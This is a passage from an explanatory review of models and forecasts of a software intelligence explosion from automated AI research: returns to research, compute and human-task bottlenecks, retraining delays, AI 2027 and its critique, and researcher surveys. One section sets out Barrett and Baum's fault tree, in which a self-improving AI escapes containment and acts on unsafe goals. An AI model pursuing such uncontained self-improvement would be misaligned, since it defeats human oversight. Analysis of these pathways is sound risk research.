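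Kaplan's information helps a little here. If Anthropic advanced the frontier while keeping most training runs below 10²⁶ operations, larger final runs can't explain all of its recent progress. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and growth in experiment compute could have contributed to that progress.

### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from other industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compared research effort with the improvements it produced in fields from agriculture to computer chips, and found that the same percentage improvement took more and more effort. Doubling the density of chips every two years took more than 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

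The philosopher David Thorstad uses these findings in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that Chalmers, Bostrom and others rely on growth assumptions they haven't justified. An intelligence explosion requires accelerating growth over many rounds of improvement, and he thinks such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence. If good ideas become harder to find, each round may bring a smaller gain than the last. He also points out that weather forecasting, like chess, has made only roughly linear gains from exponential growth in computing power.

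The value of r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With an r of 1.07 and no duplicated work, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.9 times as much research as the one before. Acceleration stops if that factor reaches two.

In the chip industry, research effort grew 18-fold over 43 years, which is just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times. Dividing the doublings in density by the doublings in effort gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold. Chip density still didn't explode, because denser chips couldn't take over the work of the people designing them. But the same study's figures for the whole American economy imply an r of only about a third, and an automated research sector with returns that low would slow down quickly. AI software could resemble either case, so evidence from software itself should count for more than either comparison.

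Thorstad's chess example also depends on the choice of scale. In the usual rating system, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. But measuring chess strength by odds instead of rating doesn't show that the extra strength would help anyone build better computers.

His demand for evidence is harder to answer. The published estimates of r make it difficult to dismiss a software explosion on the ground that returns diminish, but they are too uncertain to show that one would happen.

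*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes a weaker version of the sceptical case by comparing annual spending on AI research and development with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on the test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top, however quickly the models are improving.

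El Louadi also presents a steady decline in prediction error as evidence against an explosion. But he calculated that decline from the growth of compute, using a standard formula that converts compute into error, so it could not have shown an acceleration caused by better algorithms. The OpenAI data that Cotra and colleagues analysed come from actual models and do contain a sharp acceleration.

A more serious worry is that r itself will fall. Researchers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and Tadepalli counts this among the easy gains that AI research has already used up. If r starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.02 every time efficiency doubles, it reaches 1 after ten doublings. Progress would accelerate until AI was about a thousand times as efficient (roughly the gap between two major generations of language models) and then begin to slow.

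## Could people, compute or time hold the loop back?

The estimates of r mostly treat research labour as the only scarce input. Until an AI company automated all its researchers, it would need people for the tasks AI can't do. Even after that, it would need chips for experiments and time to run them. A shortage of any of these could stop an acceleration even if r were well above 1.

### How a scarce input limits the rest

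The harm that a shortage does depends on sigma, the elasticity of substitution. Economists usually combine two inputs with a formula like this one:

research effort = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/sigma

L is research labour and E is experiment compute. The halves give them equal weight. Both start at 1, so research effort does too. In the table, E stays fixed while AI increases L.

| Sigma | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
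|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | About 30 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

When sigma is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, so extra researchers add nothing. At 0.5, ten times as many researchers get 1.8 times as much done, and adding more could never raise that above twice as much. This limit disappears once sigma reaches 1.

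A ceiling matters because, once research effort stops rising, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this formula to AI research. Estimates from the rest of the economy put sigma between about 0.45 and 0.87. With equal weights, those values imply that an unlimited supply of AI researchers could speed up software progress by a factor of between 2 and 100. But economists usually estimate sigma from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. As the table shows, values of sigma that give similar results for a tenfold increase can give very different results for a thousandfold one.

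Forethought thinks a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible. A huge AI workforce could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the system, whereas a washing-machine factory would gain much less from extra thought. Forethought bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has measured the ceiling.

### Chips for experiments

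Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate sigma for leading AI companies. They first worked out what it would mean for a software explosion after AI had replaced human researchers. In terms of Jones's equation, where q allows for duplicated work and b for ideas getting harder to find, the conditions are:

- If sigma is above 1, r must be above 1.
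- If sigma is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in the formula must be above 1. With equal weights, r must be above 2.
- If sigma is below 1, b must be negative, so ideas must get easier to find as technology advances.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative b fairly implausible, because progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers and no help from AI. A sigma below 1 would therefore probably rule out an unlimited explosion. If sigma were only slightly below 1, though, the ceiling would be high enough to allow a large temporary one.

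Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies can easily replace people with chips, they should respond by using far more computing per employee. Whitfill and Wu found that a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing went with a 2.58% rise in computing per employee. That gives a sigma of 2.58, so chips and researchers are good substitutes.

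They then tried another version of the model, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. The number of these experiments is research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of sigma was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A negative sigma makes no sense in the model, but a sigma of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

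Both results come from the same shift in spending from people to computing. If companies were buying raw computing power, its price was falling, and they were switching to the input that was getting cheaper. If they were buying large experiments, the price was rising faster than pay because the largest models kept growing. In that case, companies spent more on experiments even as these became more expensive relative to people, which suggests that people couldn't replace them.

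There is some evidence against each version. Adding the size of the largest models to the regression completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing were the right input. The estimate of 2.58 also fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, though 2.58 is above the critical value of 1 and 0.89 is below it.

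The experiments version has a more serious data problem. No company publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they concede that their estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. The size of the ratio wouldn't matter if it stayed constant, but the figures for a single year differ so much that it's hard to know whether it did.

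Forethought offers a historical argument against the claim that a shortage of compute for near-frontier experiments would hold back algorithmic progress. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of these experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If they were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. Researchers may be able to learn enough from smaller experiments.

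More efficient algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments with models of a given capability. Research effort then doubles whatever sigma is, and the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1. This works only if experiments at a fixed level of capability remain informative. If the models used in experiments have to keep pace with the best ones, the efficiency gains go into making them more capable, and the number of useful experiments stays the same.

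Forethought tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that, despite limited computing, software alone could raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. But Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that algorithms might improve only half as fast if the compute used in training runs stopped growing. That would halve r, lowering even the estimate of 1.89 for language models to just below 1.

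### Tasks that only people can do

Until AI can do all the research, people may be the scarce input. Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead models research as a large set of tasks that are all needed for progress. Sigma now measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Nobody has estimated it for AI research, so Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61 from a model of AI's effects on the economy.

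Better technology helps in two ways. It raises capability, the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work each unit of inference compute does on those tasks. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, the model counts this as efficiency. With A as the level of technology,

share of tasks only people can do = A^(−μ)

work per unit of compute = c × A^η

where μ (mu) and η (eta) measure how strongly better technology affects each one, and c is a constant.

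Efficiency can't sustain an acceleration alone, because the remaining human tasks hold everything else up. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort can't exceed

human researchers ÷ (human-only share)^(1/(1 − sigma))

With a sigma of 0.61, unlimited AI labour could multiply research effort by about 6 if AI could do half of the tasks, and by about 370 if it could do 90% of them. But research effort can keep growing only if the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking.

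Improving AI's capabilities can't sustain the loop alone, because the supply of chips limits the size of the AI workforce. If a company's chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers and it also employs 1,000 human researchers, its total research effort can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers, however many tasks AI learns to do. New abilities only spread the same computing power over more tasks.

An explosion in this model therefore requires both

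efficiency returns = q × η/b > 1

capability returns = q × μ/((1 − sigma) × b) > 1

Efficiency returns are the usual r, applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns measure how many times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles each time cumulative research doubles. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress speeds up.

Capability is hard to measure because there is no public list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli estimates it from time horizons, assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The share of work that AI can do then depends on how much of it consists of short tasks.

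Tadepalli models long tasks with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). METR, which evaluates AI models, has timed skilled people on the tasks it uses to measure horizons, and these times give a k of 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If half of the work now requires people, that share falls to 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and 3% after three.

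METR's data show horizons doubling every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year in natural logarithms. Software accounts for about 46% of this growth and additional training compute for the rest, which doesn't count towards a software explosion. With research staff growing at 0.86 a year,

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.5

where 0.39 is 1 − sigma. (With less rounding, the result is 3.45.) Each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling on research effort 11-fold.

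Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values of the uncertain inputs.

| | Baseline | 95% of simulations | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The returns to efficiency and to capability were both above 1 in 49% of the simulations. Only efficiency fell short of 1 in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges reflect only the spread of the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, since its returns were lower than capability's in 80% of the simulations.

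The median simulation gives 2.01, well below the baseline of 3.45, because the baseline values of k and sigma are towards the favourable ends of their ranges. The baseline k comes from just 15 tasks, all between four and 18.5 hours long. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52, which would reduce capability returns to about 1.4. Setting sigma to 0 would have about the same effect, and both changes together would reduce returns to 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, so a model that can do a ten-hour test task might fail at ten hours of real research.

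Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so a shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold. The model also never reaches full automation, because the human-only share approaches zero but never gets there. And it has no separate role for AI that is much better than any person at judging which ideas to pursue. Such AI could relieve a shortage of experiments by choosing them better.

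### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as a network of arrows, each with its own elasticity, so they don't have to specify how people, chips and AI combine. They multiply the elasticities along each loop that leads from algorithmic efficiency back to its own improvement, then add up the results. The total is the current value of p in dA/dt = kA^p, and progress accelerates if it is above 1.

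Suppose that existing discoveries contribute 0.4 by making new ones easier, and more capable AI researchers contribute another 0.4. The total is 0.8, which is below 1, so progress slows down. If more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, adding 0.3, the total rises to 1.1 and progress accelerates, even though no single loop is strong enough on its own.

When several quantities build up together, such as algorithms and the chips that AI revenue pays for, the same reasoning requires a matrix. The test is whether the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, is above 1.

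A bottleneck appears in the network as an elasticity that falls over time. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing to zero, the run would still need half as much computing as before. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process. AI research could also accelerate narrowly, with rapid gains on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as optimising code, and much slower gains elsewhere.

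METR saw diminishing returns of this kind when it paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human contributors diminished much less, at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. This evidence comes from one narrow problem, where AI quickly used up the improvements it could find.

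To see whether the main loop is already strong enough, Cunningham and colleagues divide it into three parts:

r × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1

They set r to 1 and measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which models gain about 4.5 points when effective compute doubles, or 6.5 points when it rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The product reaches 1 if each extra point raises research effort by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

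Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough, though it is getting stronger.

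The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because staff probably overestimated their gains and people are only one input to research. If people account for a third of research effort, as one estimate of their share of training costs suggests, a 9% gain in their productivity raises total research effort by only about 3%.

Other uncertainties could push the result the other way. The 9% is an average, and recent models seem to have helped more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last nine points, each point was worth 15%, which equals the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. It would be 19% if r were 0.83, as estimated from computer chess, and 8% if r were 1.89, as estimated for language models. The 9% estimate is above the lower of these thresholds.

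The calculation also dates from September 2026, before METR published its November report on the pace of progress inside Anthropic.

### Delays

Some obstacles lengthen every round of improvement without changing whether each round is shorter than the last. Forethought argues that a shortage of data would work this way. Today's models learned AI research from a huge amount of human writing and code, and no such material will exist for methods AI invents. Companies also improve their data by paying human experts for good examples. Once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to produce better examples itself, which is harder.

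Suppose successive rounds would take 12, 9 and 7 months with plenty of data. If a data shortage made each round 50% longer, they would take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, so progress would still accelerate, but later. If the shortage got worse and made the three rounds 50%, 125% and 240% longer, they would take about 18, 20 and 24 months, and progress would no longer accelerate. Forethought argues that a shortage would lengthen every round by about the same percentage, but has no measurements to support this.

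Developers also have to train new models from scratch, which takes time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates very roughly that, without this delay, software efficiency would have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled. That corresponds to a p of 1.2.

With retraining, the company also has to halve the length of its training runs. It can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so p falls only slightly, to about 1.17.

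The delay matters much more if automation comes suddenly, before training runs have had time to get shorter. Forethought simulated this with AI research already about ten times as fast as it is today. The table shows how many months pass before the modelled efficiency becomes infinite.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
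|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, but doesn't prevent it. Some improvements, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways to run a finished model, need no new training run and could shorten these times.

The simulated infinity requires training runs to keep shrinking towards zero length. Halving the computation halves the time only if enough chips can work on it at once, and some steps in a training run can't start until earlier ones finish. If these steps set a minimum length for a run, growth could still be extremely fast, but Ord's argument about generation time rules out a singularity.

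Experiments also take time, and adding researchers can shorten that time only so much. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. Today's engineers couldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them joined the team, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. In Jones's equation, duplicated work makes extra researchers less useful, but enough of them can still produce any speed of progress. Trammell thinks the speed of progress has a ceiling at any given time, which depends on how well researchers can divide up the work, coordinate and combine their results.

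Better technology can raise the ceiling. Trammell's example is software that coordinates teams of AI agents, which lets one project use more computing at once. The outcome depends on how fast such technology improves. If it improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual predictions hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied which of these is likely. The usual estimates of r therefore can't establish that an explosion would follow automation, although a value below 1 still counts against an explosion.

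Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the effect of delays from the strength of the feedback. The model follows a small improvement through one development cycle after another. Its central quantity is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the next system) ÷ rate at which progress gets harder

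If this number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from cycle to cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. The number might be low even when an AI system suggests excellent ideas, if the company can't test them or build them into its next model.

Delays limit how fast improvements can build on one another, but they don't determine whether this happens, because the length of the cycle isn't part of this formula. However much research a company does, the effect of a small improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect grows at most 2.25-fold in a year. Extra staff and chips, like k in the equation dA/dt = kA^p, can speed up progress without moving the reproduction number past 1.

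Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that AI is driving its own improvement, and a system that has just passed the threshold may look ordinary. The number can also fall below 1 again as discoveries get harder, and rise again after a breakthrough makes new ones possible.

Feedback can speed up progress even if it never reaches the threshold. In one set of Burtsev's simulations, AI takes 72 years to get from roughly human level to superintelligence without feedback, 53 years with feedback below the threshold, and less than half a year with the strongest feedback. Burtsev chose the parameters for illustration, and no one has directly measured the most important ones.

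The threshold can also apply to a whole industry. Suppose each improvement at one company leads to 0.7 as much further improvement there and 0.4 as much at its only competitor, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. If the same is true of the competitor, each company's reproduction number is 0.7, but the number for the two together is 1.1. Someone measuring progress inside only one company could conclude that the feedback was fading while progress across the industry was accelerating.

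## How are probabilities and dates drawn from the models?

An equation such as dA/dt = kA^p gives one outcome for each set of inputs but doesn't show how likely those inputs are. To get a probability or a date, forecasters add up the chances of separate paths, run a model thousands of times with different inputs, ask experts, or revise an older forecast when new evidence arrives. All of these methods rely on judgements that are hard to see in the final number.

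### Combining paths

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 0.3 chance of leading to superhuman intelligence by some date, brain emulation 0.2 and biological enhancement 0.1. If the paths are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.50, so the chance that at least one succeeds is also about 0.50. If the less likely paths succeed only when AI does, that chance is 0.3. If success on one path rules out the others, it is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6.

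Real paths depend on some of the same things, such as powerful computers, and a world war could stop work on all three. Suppose there is an even chance that computers keep improving. If they do, the three paths have chances of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and if they don't, every path fails. Each path still has the same overall chance as before, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now ½ × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.40. Success on one path can also make another more likely to succeed, as it would if superhuman AI quickly worked out how to emulate a brain. The chance of at least one success would stay the same in that case.

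Forecasters can make the opposite mistake with a long chain of conditions. Someone who lists ten things that must all happen before an intelligence explosion, and gives each an 80% chance, gets 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. That is correct only if each 80% already assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard to automate, and each condition has a 98% chance if it is easy and a 62% chance if it is hard. The average for each condition is still 80%, but the chance that all ten hold is 41%, almost four times as high. Forecasters can also lower the result by splitting one condition into three.

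In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates used conditional probabilities to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Bates argues that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and prefers to report that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. But if a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 3% or 50%, the probability of a catastrophe is the average, 18%, not the median, 3%. Most of that 18% comes from the 50% case, which could be any number above 3% without changing the median.

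### Fault trees

Engineers who study nuclear accidents use fault trees, diagrams that join events with an AND gate when all of them must happen and with an OR gate when any one is enough. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for a catastrophe caused by a self-improving AI.

In the tree, an intelligence explosion ends badly only if six conditions all hold. Superintelligence must be possible, somebody must build an AI that can start improving itself, and attempts to contain it must fail. People must also fail to make its goals safe, the AI must not make them safe itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on them. The second condition can be met by an AI of novel design, a brain emulation, or something else. Emulation works only if its scanning, reconstruction and simulation steps all succeed. Only part of the tree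 concerns whether an intelligence explosion happens, and the rest concerns whether it ends badly.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the inputs too uncertain. They were also unsure about the logic. One gate, labelled "AND/OR?", joins four safety measures that developers could build into an AI before it starts to improve itself. Any one measure might be enough, or all four might be necessary. If each has an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance that safety fails is 0.8% in the first case and 76% in the second. More precise estimates of the four inputs would hardly narrow that gap. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate its own probability. If the two versions are equally likely, the chance that safety fails is 38%.

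The tree also has "other" branches for possibilities that nobody has thought of. These make it more complete, but a forecaster has little basis for assigning them probabilities. Shared causes also complicate the calculation. Barrett and Baum include boards that review risky research and could block any of the routes to a self-improving AI, so those routes aren't independent even though the diagram shows them as separate branches.

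### From ranges to dates

Simulations can handle quantities that change over time and affect one another. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. The calculation divides the extra effective compute needed to train the more capable AI by the rate at which effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the less capable one, though anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible. The growth rate depends on how quickly software and hardware improve and how quickly spending on the largest training run rises.

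Davidson first assumed that effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders of magnitude would take eight years. The table shows how the estimate changed as the model became more detailed.

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Distance divided by speed, with no help from AI | 8 |
| More careful treatment of human investment and its bottlenecks | 12 |
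| AI also speeds up research and economic growth | 5 |
| Inputs vary across their plausible ranges | About 4 |
| AI research may be easier to automate than other work | About 3 |

The last two rows come from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each uncertain input from a range the modeller has chosen, runs the model, records the result and starts again with new values. The median is the time by which half of the runs have reached full automation.

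A small example shows how much the result depends on the ranges the modeller chooses. Suppose the distance is 2, 4 or 8 orders of magnitude and the speed is 0.5 or 1 order of magnitude a year. The six combinations take 2, 4, 4, 8, 8 and 16 years, so half of them finish within five years. If the modeller chooses distances of 1, 2 and 4 instead, five of the six do, which raises the share from 50% to 83% without any new evidence about AI.

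The share of runs in which an event happens depends on which cases the modeller chose and whether the equations are right, so it is not the probability of the event. Many simulations also draw each input separately, although favourable values may occur together. Davidson's times include only runs that reach full automation by 2100.

Davidson adjusted the results by eye to allow for sudden jumps in capability and for delays in training and deploying AI, neither of which the model represents well. The next table compares the simulation's results with the adjusted beliefs. At the 10% mark, for example, there is a 10% chance that the change takes no longer than the time shown.

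| | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (years) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| Davidson's own beliefs (years) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 20 |

The medians are almost the same, but Davidson's own beliefs cover a much wider range. A forecaster can make this kind of adjustment explicit. Tadepalli's simulations met both conditions for an explosion 49% of the time. Someone who gives that model a 60% chance of being adequate, and otherwise puts the chance of an explosion at 20%, should estimate 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.2, or about 37%. The 60% and 20% are guesses, but quoting the 49% as a probability means assuming that the model is certainly right.

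Davidson's model also gives a median date of 2043 for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks. An earlier framework, which used comparisons with biology to estimate the compute needed for training, gave 2053. Both used the same compute estimates, so the ten-year difference comes from other assumptions, including higher spending and AI's help with research.

In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), a forward-looking investor decides how much of the economy's output to spend on chips and research, whereas Davidson made assumptions about how quickly investment would rise. Increases in effective compute automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment. The model assumes that investors foresee the returns and act on them. If real investors are more cautious, automation will arrive later than the model predicts, even if the technology is just as promising.

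### The curve behind AI 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. The forecasting group behind it, the AI Futures Project, published its simulations alongside the scenario. The group later clarified that the year in the title had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the most likely year can come well before the median, the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened.

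The simulations predicted the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work much faster and more cheaply than a person. One version started from a 15-minute time horizon at an 80% success rate, with the horizon doubling in 4.5 months. About 40% of the probability was on a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which corresponds to a p of about 1.15 in the equation dA/dt = kA^p.

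A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code and showed in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that this curve reaches infinity after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. The table compares this curve with ordinary exponential growth. The calculations leave out any further speed-up from AI's help with research and assume 2,000 working hours in a year. The targets of 1.5 months and ten years are the horizons that two of the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need.

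| Starting horizon and target | Each doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

The two forecasters' targets differed by a factor of 80, but on the accelerating curve this changes the date by only eight months. Even starting with a horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the date by only 16 months. Once a forecaster has chosen this curve, evidence about how capable AI is today hardly affects the date.

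The original model treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the most important inputs. It also implied that AI research was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. To show that the data were too limited to support a precise forecast, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the same time horizons. Both fit the past data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Across six possible curves, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

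Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, replied that they would fix several mistakes, and they paid titotal $500 for finding them. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought some acceleration plausible because longer tasks may need few new skills. For example, going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks might be much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They also argued that a forecast should include important factors even without data on them. Lifland's revised model had a median of 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, and still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

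This criticism seriously weakens the claim that the time-horizon data pointed to 2027. It doesn't show that 2027 was wrong, and most of titotal's own curves reach a superhuman coder within ten years.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model with three stages. AI first automates coding, then learns to choose good experiments (a skill called research taste), and then drives an intelligence explosion. The group still used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute would be needed to automate coding. By August 2026 it thought this method had "huge weaknesses", partly because disagreements about the shape of the curve lead to vastly different predictions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

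One way to forecast from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, is to subtract 1, so that no help counts as zero, and estimate how long the result takes to double. If AI made engineers twice as fast, the result would be 1. If it doubled every six months, it would reach 16 after two years, and engineers would be 17 times as fast as without AI. Uplift is closer than a time horizon to what matters for the feedback loop, but a forecaster must still decide what level of uplift counts as automation and whether the growth will stay exponential.

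### What AI researchers expect

Surveys combine the judgement of many people, who may consider things the models leave out. Müller and Bostrom (2016) found in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

For the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. All had recently published at leading AI venues, and each gave three pairs of probabilities and years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060.

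Other respondents, asked about occupations instead of tasks, gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116, almost 70 years later, although the two questions describe nearly the same event. A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. Respondents who gave the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Because these forecasts move by decades with the wording, they are weak evidence about whether something will happen in 2030 or 2040.

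In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that experts had generally expected too little progress, and that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had expected even less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since the progress they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

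Predicting human-level AI is also different from predicting an intelligence explosion. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29% of respondents thought the argument for an explosion was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% put its chances at about even, and 50% considered it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within 30 years. Many respondents therefore seem to have expected faster progress without a sudden explosion.

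Interviews can show why people hold such views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed, and 25 agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The others came from other businesses and nonprofits.

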